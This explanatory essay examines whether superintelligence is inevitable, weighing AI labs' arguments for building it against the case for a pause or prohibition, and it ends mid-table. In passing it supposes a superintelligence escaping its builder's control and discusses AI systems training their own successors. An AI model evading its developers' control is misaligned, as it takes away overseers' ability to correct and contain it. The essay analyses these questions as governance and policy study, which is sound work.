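# Is superintelligence inevitable? How AI labs have justified building it, and the case that it can be delayed or prevented

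## What superintelligence is, and three things "inevitable" can mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but a handful of companies are trying. Some of their leaders have said that the world could not realistically stop it, and have given this as a reason to build it themselves. Their critics answer that building it is a choice, and that governments can forbid it. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how well countries could check on one another, and some arises because people use "inevitable" for at least three different claims.

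### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the milestone before superintelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ on which people it must match and on how much of the work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult and tests AI systems with the kinds of exercises psychologists use to measure human abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. It also lists a much stricter definition, which requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets the bar lower, at the median human.

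Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a mind that far outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". The DeepMind definition, from Genewein and colleagues, is much more demanding. It requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, meets neither definition because it does only one thing. A system could meet Bostrom's definition years before it met DeepMind's, so two people who disagree about whether superintelligence is inevitable may be picturing different machines.

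The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs. They spend much of their money on compute, the chips and processing that train and run AI models. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The lab starts with a network of adjustable numbers, gives it data or tasks, and repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the network's performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the result "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind* (2026). A run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include academics and lab staff.

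Genewein and colleagues split the growth behind AI progress into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, though they caution that the trend may not last. Hardware and spending depend on factories and money, while better algorithms depend more on ideas (and on compute for experiments), so a freeze on new data centres would probably slow AI progress but not stop it.

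Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which speeds up the next round of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full version, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Chan and colleagues use r, the returns to research effort, to describe whether progress in such a loop would accelerate or fade. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, but each improvement also enlarges the AI workforce that does the research. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. Progress keeps its pace if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is above 1.

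The estimates they cite, for three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But experiments need compute, useful data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a three-month training run will still take three months until someone finds a faster way to train. Chan and colleagues found mixed evidence on the compute constraint and no direct evidence on long training runs.

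### Where AI stands in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Changes inside the labs get less attention but probably matter more to whether superintelligence is inevitable. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in March. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's research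 organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. People still set the broad research directions and decide whether to release a model.

### Three claims under one word

Suppose only five labs can build superintelligence. Each lab either stops or carries on, which gives 32 possible combinations.

The **strong claim** is that someone builds superintelligence in all 32 cases, even the one where every lab stops. Anyone who holds it expects a worldwide ban to fail however well governments enforce it, because a sixth developer will turn up or a later generation will start again. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) comes close to this claim when it describes superintelligence as "inherently part of the technological path we are on".

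The **practical claim** is more modest. On this view, there would be no superintelligence if all five labs stopped, but worldwide coordination is too unlikely, or its drawbacks too great, for anyone to count on it. For example, OpenAI writes in the same post that stopping would take "something like a global surveillance regime".

The **single-actor claim** concerns only the five combinations in which exactly one lab drops out. Anthropic says that if one lab like itself paused alone, this would change which lab leads but accomplish much less than a joint pause. People make the same claim about countries.

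The single-actor claim can be true while the strong and practical claims are both false. In fishing, for example, one trawler that stays in harbour does little for the cod, because the other boats catch what it leaves behind. A quota that every boat keeps can save the stock. If the fleets can agree on a quota and enforce it without too much hardship, the collapse of the fishery is not inevitable in the strong or the practical sense, even though no single boat can prevent it.

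Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by lab employees. He wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His claim is about what labs are willing to do, not what one lab would achieve by stopping, but a lab that expects to achieve nothing by stopping has an obvious reason to be unwilling.

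Anyone who accepts the strong claim or the practical claim must also accept the single-actor claim, but the single-actor claim alone supports neither of the others. For instance, a rival's release of a better model is decent evidence that stopping alone would not work, but very weak evidence about whether the rival would sign an agreement. The strong and practical claims also contradict each other, because accepting the practical claim means accepting that a universal halt would succeed.

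The five-lab picture is too simple in at least two ways. The list of possible developers grows as AI gets cheaper to build, so "everyone" may come to mean a great many companies and governments. The picture also leaves out time, since "someone will build it" would be true whether it happened in 2028 or 2128. If a halt held for thirty years and then broke down, believers in the strong claim could say they had been right, but the world would still have had thirty years to prepare. So a person can think superintelligence is inevitable in the long run and still want very much to delay it.

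Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. A more careful version is that competition spreads powerful technologies whatever most people would prefer, because states and firms that refuse them lose ground to those that adopt them. This version fits the practical claim better than the strong claim, since rivals sometimes agree to limit what they compete over.

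The labs' recent writing is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. Anthropic states that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable", although that is only one possible route to superintelligence. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI treats slowing the whole field as a decision the world could make as AI gets closer to recursive self-improvement.

### From "it will happen" to "so we may build it"

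In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds of more than 60% that an AI model will have trained its own successor from start to finish by the end of 2028, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This is a forecast, and right or wrong, it implies nothing about whether Anthropic or anyone else should train such a model.

To get from a forecast to a justification one needs an extra premise. Written out, the argument looks like this:

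1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. If someone will do a thing whether or not we do it, then we may do it.
3. So we may build superintelligence.

The second premise is the argument's only moral claim, and it doesn't mention AI. Stated this baldly, it is false. A man who passes a shop with a smashed window during a riot may be right that the shelves will be bare by morning, but it would still be wrong for him to take a television.

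A defender can revise the premise to say that we may do the thing if our taking part makes the outcome no worse. This is far more plausible, but raising the forecast from 60% to 99% would not help show that a lab meets this condition. The lab would have to be at least as careful as whoever would otherwise take its place, and its entry would have to do little to bring the date forward or provoke rivals into spending more.

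When senior people at frontier labs predict recursive self-improvement, they are partly predicting what their own companies will do. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. If each lab carries on because it expects the others to, the first premise could be true mainly because the labs believe it. It would be no less true for a lab deciding alone, but a credible agreement could change it.

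Pachocki expects progress to reach recursive self-improvement if AI development "continues along its current path", but he adds that he does not mean that greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice for the field. He asks for a "conscious choice on how to proceed", which his forecast leaves open because it depends on the current path continuing.

### Pacing, a pause and a prohibition

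People who think we have a choice about superintelligence disagree about what to choose. One option is pacing, which means deliberately slowing or capping progress in the most advanced AI. Labs would keep training better models, but no faster than some agreed limit.

A pause stops all frontier development temporarily. Anthropic points out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. These terms are hard to settle in advance, but without them, a pause could lapse at the first dispute or continue with no agreed way to end it.

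A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban that would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.

A prohibition with conditions like these can look like a long pause, but it stays in force until someone makes the case for lifting it, whereas a fixed-term pause ends unless someone makes the case for extending it. A pause at the frontier also covers more, because it halts the training of all the most capable models, including those that would fall well short of superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence leaves the rest of AI alone, provided that regulators can tell before a training run begins what sort of system it will produce, which may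 be hard. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

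## OpenAI's 2023 argument that superintelligence cannot safely be stopped

On May 22, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a post of about 800 words. Most of the post is a plan for regulating the most powerful AI systems. Near the end, they give two reasons why OpenAI is building such systems despite the risks. They expect the technology to lead to a much better world, and believe it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop people from creating it.

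They support the second reason with four claims: the upsides are tremendous, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, the number of actors building it is growing fast, and it is part of the technological path the world is already on. They argue that stopping it would therefore take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They conclude that "we have to get it right."

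### The four premises

The upsides explain why people would want to build superintelligence. A government that expects faster growth, new medicines and a stronger army will hesitate to sign a ban, and if it does sign, it will have a reason to cheat. This supports the practical claim. The upsides also support the single-actor claim, because when one lab stops, its rivals still want them. They don't support the strong claim, because wanting superintelligence doesn't guarantee that anyone will build it.

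How much the upsides tempt a government depends on who receives them. A drug discovered by one country's AI will eventually treat patients elsewhere, so other countries can hope to benefit without racing. But profits and military power go mostly to whoever builds superintelligence first. Altman and his colleagues also warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, which the builder would suffer along with everyone else. A government that believed this warning would find superintelligence much less attractive.

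As costs fall, more people can try to build superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' estimates of hardware and algorithm gains together imply that a given system gets 4.5 times cheaper every year. At that rate, a system that costs $10 billion today would cost about $5 million in five years. Nobody knows what superintelligence would cost, but inspectors who looked only for $10 billion projects would soon miss most of the projects that mattered.

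This premise probably supports the practical claim more than the other three do. If costs kept falling for long enough, it would also lend some support to the strong claim, because no government can check what everyone does with a laptop. But costs fall because chipmakers and researchers work to lower them, and an agreement that slowed their work would also slow the fall. So one can't assume that superintelligence will become cheap by a fixed date when asking whether a ban would last.

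The growing number of actors most directly supports the single-actor claim, because losing one developer matters much less when there are thirty serious developers than when there are three. It also supports the practical claim, because an agreement would need more signatures and each party would have more others to distrust. The count alone can mislead, though, because thirty developers who all rent computers from the same two companies would be easier to police than ten who each own a data centre.

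The remark about the technological path is harder to interpret. It may mean that ordinary AI research leads to superintelligence, so that a company that only wants a better AI programmer or chemist ends up with most of what it needs to build a superintelligence. A ban would then block those better programmers and chemists too, which supports the practical claim. Or the remark may mean that technology is heading toward superintelligence whatever people decide, which is the strong claim. This second reading fits the rest of the sentence badly. If superintelligence were coming regardless, its cost and the number of people building it would make no difference, and a surveillance regime could not stop it, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever write only that success "isn't guaranteed".

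The first meaning conflicts with another part of the post. OpenAI wants to exempt companies and open-source projects from licences and audits as long as their models stay below a "significant capability threshold". That exemption makes sense only if regulators can draw a usable line between ordinary AI and the dangerous kind. If they can, they could ban the dangerous kind without depriving the world of the better chemist.

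### From the premises to surveillance

OpenAI's reasoning seems to be that if many people want superintelligence, can afford it and can reach it by ordinary research, a ban has to catch all of them, which requires watching all of them. That reasoning depends on how small a successful project could be. Inspectors could watch buildings if superintelligence takes a vast data centre, but they would have to watch people if a few people could build it in a rented flat. In that case, the phrase "global surveillance regime" would be about right.

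The premises also concern only the difficulty of stopping. Altman and his co-founders say that stopping would be risky too, but they never explain the risk. They may mean the danger of a world authority with the power to spy on everyone. They may also mean an overhang, an idea Brockman had used in a talk the month before to defend OpenAI's practice of releasing its models step by step. *Superintelligence* (2023), a paragraph-by-paragraph critique of the post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, explains that if AI development stops while chips, algorithms and data keep improving separately, capability will jump when somebody combines them again. The jump would be smaller if the halt also covered chips and algorithms.

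Three months earlier, OpenAI had made the narrower statement that it did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop the development of AGI forever, because the upside was so great. That statement covers only a permanent ban, which is harder to sustain than a temporary halt because it has to survive every fall in development costs and every change of government.

### The controls OpenAI proposed

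The surveillance sentence fits poorly with the rest of the May post, in which OpenAI proposes a good deal of control. Governments could combine the leading efforts into one joint project, or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, would oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deploys a model. Altman and his colleagues write that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gives them "some hope" that the plan is workable. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

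One can read all this as consistent, because limiting growth is easier than stopping it. Developers who may still improve and sell their models have less reason to cheat than developers who must shut down. A limit can also work despite some cheating. Suppose capability fits on a single scale, the licensed labs may double theirs each year, and a hidden project starts with a tenth as much and doubles at the same pace. After five years the hidden project still has a tenth of the licensed labs' capability, and they can probably defend against whatever it builds. If the licensed labs freeze instead, the hidden project overtakes them during the fourth year. On this reading, OpenAI meant its inspectorate to ensure that careful developers reached superintelligence first, not to prevent it.

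But the monitoring needed to enforce a cap on growth would also work for a halt. An inspector who can tell 20% growth from 40% can presumably tell zero from 20%, and a cap of zero is a pause. If tracking compute and energy reveals every project big enough to matter, nobody needs to watch the whole population to stop those projects. If projects can escape the tracking, they can also escape the cap. The four premises apply to a cap too: large upsides tempt people to exceed it, falling costs help them do so in secret, and inspectors must check each additional developer.

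The consistent reading is probably closer to what the three men meant, since they argue for building superintelligence in an orderly way. But on that reading, their second reason is narrower than it sounds. They make a fair case that a permanent ban would be hard to maintain, but they give almost no argument against a halt of several years overseen by the inspectors they propose.

### How readers took it in 2023

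Much of the press picked up only the surveillance sentence. The Independent's headline was *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, and its story began with a warning from OpenAI that superintelligence was "unavoidable". In the trade press, The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* covered the regulatory plan first and at greater length, but it also reported that the founders thought superintelligence inevitable. Neither "impossible" nor "inevitable" appears in the post. Within days, readers had turned a practical claim into the strong claim, though the line about the technological path encouraged that reading.

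Senator Cory Booker expressed a similar view at a Senate hearing the week before, where Altman testified: "There's no way to put this genie in the bottle."

The Algorithmic Bridge was more sceptical. Its writer complained that Altman and his co-founders had defined superintelligence only as something far beyond AGI, without defining AGI, and suggested that their forecast might be self-fulfilling. He also doubted that they believed in their own cap, because OpenAI had just rejected a public call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Anyone who opposes a pause because of overhang should worry about a cap for the same reason. Yet he dismissed proposals for collective coordination as "doomed to fail", since many people don't believe that superintelligence is a threat or even a possibility. He therefore repeated the practical claim, although he disliked the post. This also weakens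 his complaint about a self-fulfilling forecast, which holds only if people could have chosen differently.

### Why a technology might arrive anyway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most careful version of the idea that possible technologies will eventually be developed. His technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He repeated the conjecture in 2014 when writing about superintelligence.

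He argues that if nobody funds work on some capability, the rest of science will still advance and instruments will still improve, making the neglected problem easier until "even a tiny effort will succeed". This is a problem for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence but let the rest of science continue, because chips built for film studios and brain scans meant for neurologists would still make superintelligence easier to build.

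Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do it, even though research continues. Supporters of a permanent ban hope for the second outcome, and Bostrom's reasoning can't rule it out, because somebody still has to make the effort, however tiny.

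The conjecture also includes no date, so at most it supports the strong claim without a deadline. It also doesn't imply that people will use a capability once they have it. Bostrom thinks the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and cultures that receive them, and in 2014 he argued that this leaves ample reason to steer research even if the conjecture is true. He also noted that scientists often object that a funding cut is futile because somebody abroad will do the work anyway, but they almost never say the same about a funding increase, which should be just as futile by that reasoning.

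In October 2025 Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published *The future of AI is already written*. It is probably the plainest recent statement of the strong claim, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. The company compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers "only delay the inevitable". Bostrom was more cautious and never claimed that the order was fixed. For someone who wants safety research to come before superintelligence, the order matters most. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, summed up the company's message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", and replied that people can deliberately bring some technologies forward ahead of others. Even Mechanize grants that barriers cause delay, though, and a government would mainly want to know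 how long the delay would last.

#### Competition as the mechanism

Bostrom doesn't say who would make the tiny effort. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has an answer that he developed as an academic and explained in a 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Historians who reject determinism often say that a technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

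He describes this careful version of determinism as a process of selection. Once one group gains wealth or military strength from a technology, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. Each society makes a free choice, but over a century those that don't adopt the technology become poorer or weaker, or are taken over by another society.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan eventually lost the craft. Japan suffered no consequences until 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived in steamships, demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to end. He promised to return the next year with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new Japanese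 government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

The story supports Dafoe, but it also shows the limit of his mechanism. The ban held within Japan for roughly two centuries because one government ruled every gunmaker. It failed when people from outside the shogun's rule arrived. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island and hard to invade.

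Actual defeats are rare, but Dafoe's argument doesn't depend on them being common, because people imagine what a rival would do to them and adjust in advance, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. A lab does the same when it speeds up because it expects a competitor to, even if the competitor had no such plans. Dafoe also says that some of the basic ideas behind today's AI are decades old and had to wait for cheap compute. Once compute is cheap, he says, any PhD student can experiment, so somebody will soon find what had been missing. These points support OpenAI's premises about cost and the technological path better than its post did.

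The argument holds only if the technology gives its users an advantage and competitors are free to use it. Superintelligence that escaped its builder's control might not give its builder an advantage. If a rule binds all the competitors, none gains an advantage and the pressure on the others disappears. Dafoe accepts that circumstances can weaken the process, and says that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, although talk of falling behind an adversary still influences governments. His critics object that talk of inevitability leaves citizens unable to imagine alternatives. He answers that people who want to change history should know where they will meet resistance, so that they can direct their effort where its effects will last. That is a reason to look for a rule that covers all the competitors, and Dafoe's theory does not show that such a rule is unattainable.

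#### Effective accelerationism

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, also see superintelligence as inevitable, but they welcome it. Someone using the name Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

Effective accelerationists argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, and that arrangements that do this better are far more likely to exist in the future. They see life and intelligence as results of this tendency, along with capitalism, since it directs resources to the organisations that use them best. They want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. According to the movement's manifesto, which Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*, the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

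A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body's nutrients should return to the ecosystem. The reply is fair, because the existence of a tendency in nature doesn't establish what people should do. The claim of inevitability has another problem. If people can speed the process up, as e/acc supporters hope, they have some influence over its pace and may be able to slow it down.

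Jezos and bayeslord think it is "practically impossible" to steer a society from the top, because society is chaotic and the people in charge never have enough information. In their view, even total surveillance wouldn't help, because rulers would still rely on models simple enough for humans to understand, and corruption at the top would spread downwards. This goes further than OpenAI, which had written only that surveillance might not work. The argument has some force against planning a whole economy, but banning one activity requires much less. For example, an inspector can shut down an unlicensed reactor without a theory of how the economy will develop.

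### Ten developers and one rule

Superintelligence is harder to stop when more developers are trying to build it. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year, and their chances are independent. The chance that all ten fail in one year is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Over five years, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

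Now suppose the ten developers accept a common rule, and inspectors enforce it well enough to cut each one's yearly chance to 1%. The table also shows what happens if one developer stops alone, or if one stays outside the rule.

| Situation | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| All ten work freely | 65% | 99% |
| One stops, nine carry on | 61% | 99% |
| The rule binds all ten | 10% | 39% |
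| The rule binds nine, one works freely | 18% | 62% |

A developer who stops alone barely changes the chance of superintelligence, as the single-actor claim predicts. A rule covering all ten developers delays the point at which that chance passes one half from about eight months to nearly seven years. But if one developer stays outside the rule, more than a third of the rule's reduction in the five-year chance is lost. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on whether one rule can cover every developer. Falling costs make that harder by adding developers. With fifty instead of ten, the chance of superintelligence within five years is 92% even when all fifty are under the rule.

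Real developers are not independent. Most use similar methods, so if those methods have a fatal flaw, they will all fail together. Suppose there is an even chance of such a flaw, and that without it each developer has a 20% chance of succeeding each year. Each still has a 10% chance in the first year, on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds within five years with no rule falls from 99% to 50%. Developers may also depend on the same suppliers. If all ten buy their chips from a few factories, a rule that governments enforce at the factories applies even to a developer who refused to sign any agreement.

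The rule in this example delays superintelligence without preventing it. If each developer's chance of building it stays at 1% a year, the total chance reaches 87% after twenty years and keeps rising towards certainty, much as Bostrom's conjecture would suggest. This happens only because the yearly chance never shrinks. If improving enforcement halved the combined yearly chance each year, starting from about 10%, the total chance over all time would be about 18%. Falling costs would push the yearly chance back up, so for a ban to last, enforcement would have to improve faster than superintelligence got cheaper to build.

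## "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

A developer who leaves a crowded field barely changes the chance that someone builds superintelligence. Some people who fear superintelligence have concluded from this that they should help to build it. If others are going to do it anyway, they reason, the world will be safer with a careful developer among the leaders. This is the replaceability argument, and it is a large part of why OpenAI and Anthropic exist. Written out in full, it runs:

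1. Others will build superintelligence even if we do not.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
3. We would be more careful than the developers who would otherwise lead.
4. To have much influence on how others build it, we must be at the frontier ourselves.
5. Our joining the race adds less danger than our care removes.
6. So we should join it.

The first line is only the single-actor claim, so the argument can hold even if a worldwide halt is possible. But if a halt is possible, a careful group could also use its money and reputation to campaign for one. The argument omits this option because it compares joining the race only with doing nothing.

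### From Altman's email to OpenAI's charter

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers and make the technology belong to the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which came out in litigation between the two men.

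Altman doesn't explain in those lines what Google would do wrong. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him later that year, hoped it would be a counterweight to Google's dominance in AI, according to Fortune (2023). He was especially worried about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. In a 2017 email that The Tech Emails lists among the court exhibits, Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," and added that he and Brockman were concerned too. Sutskever was explaining why Musk shouldn't have that kind of control over OpenAI either. So within two years of founding OpenAI to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, its founders were worried about one another controlling it. Musk left and later started xAI to compete with OpenAI.

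OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that to address AGI's effects on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

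This promise follows from the replaceability argument. A lab that builds AI only because the alternative is worse has no reason to continue once the alternative is just as good, and continuing only adds pressure to hurry. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the promise among the features of the company's structure that gave it the right incentives. The promise is weak because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and a company founded on distrust of its rivals will rarely decide in their favour.

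In April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that leave out the promise, Euronews (2026) reported, although the old charter was still on its website in June. Earlier that April, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology widely so that "no one" has the ring. In 2015 he had wanted better people than Google to build AGI first. Sharing the technology widely is a different goal, and it gives OpenAI less reason to step aside for a careful rival.

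### Anthropic's founding rationale

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company justified working at the frontier by arguing that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need those models to study them. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes the company as a bet that, since powerful AI is probably coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused developers among the leaders.

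Amodei (2026), now Anthropic's chief executive, explained how the bet should work in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a lab that shows responsible practices are possible puts pressure on the others to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says Anthropic was meant to make the total risk from AI lower than it would be "if we didn't exist".

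The best evidence for this is the effect that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had on other labs. The policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards Anthropic would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. Within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, according to Anthropic (2026), and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require companies to publish such documents.

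It is weaker evidence for the claim that only a frontier lab could have had this effect. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, recalls that he developed and pitched the basic idea in 2023 with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. So the idea came at least partly from outside the labs, and it may have needed only one willing lab to get started.

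### Amodei's case against stopping

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the fullest argument that others would keep building AI if one developer stopped. He describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in about 2027, and to advise a government on how to respond. He thinks an honest adviser would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century. A government that sees AI this way will be very reluctant to let another country have it first.

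Amodei calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation, so its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or perhaps once they controlled fire. If one company doesn't build it, he says, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the economic and military value is enormous and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal.

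He also doubts that the democracies would restrain themselves. AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and American policymakers have largely rejected even the modest measures Anthropic asked for, such as tighter controls on chip exports. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that it is very hard for civilisation to restrain it in any way.

What Amodei proposed in January was a "slight moderation". The democracies would deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow them for a few years. The democracies could then spend part of that lead on building more carefully, with a common legal framework to restrain their own companies. (By September he was calling for the whole frontier to slow down.)

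The remark about the transistor is the strong claim, and like Bostrom's conjecture, it has no date. The sentence about other companies is the single-actor claim, which a law covering all of them would answer. The argument therefore depends mostly on the authoritarian countries. How China would behave is a factual question, but Amodei's own plan weakens his point about enforcement. If the democracies can slow a country for years by withholding chips, they have some means of enforcing a limit on it without its consent. Chip controls may be too leaky or too temporary to support a halt, but he doesn't argue that in the essay.

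Early in the essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity "false and self-fulfilling". The belief that nobody can stop AI is also self-fulfilling.

His claim that others would build AI nearly as fast without Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top. If Anthropic hardly affects the pace, it has done little harm by joining. But the same competition for customers and staff that makes rivals copy its safeguards should make them copy its better models too. In November Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that being ahead "accelerates the field". A lab could still affect safety a lot and speed only a little, but it would need to explain why rivals copy its safeguards and not its models.

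### What Anthropic promises about pausing

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Many readers took this as a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Karnofsky says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression.

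Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on February 24, 2026, and gives its reasons in the introduction to the current version, dated July. The old policy called for Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk is what matters, and that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It has moved the most demanding safeguards into industry-wide recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

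In the announcement, Anthropic gives more practical reasons. Its tests for dangerous abilities were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high. The US government had become less interested in regulation. A single company might also be unable to put some of the safeguards for later models in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

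Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that Hassabis and Amodei had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

The remaining commitments to delay apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

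| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It is clearly well ahead of every rival | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
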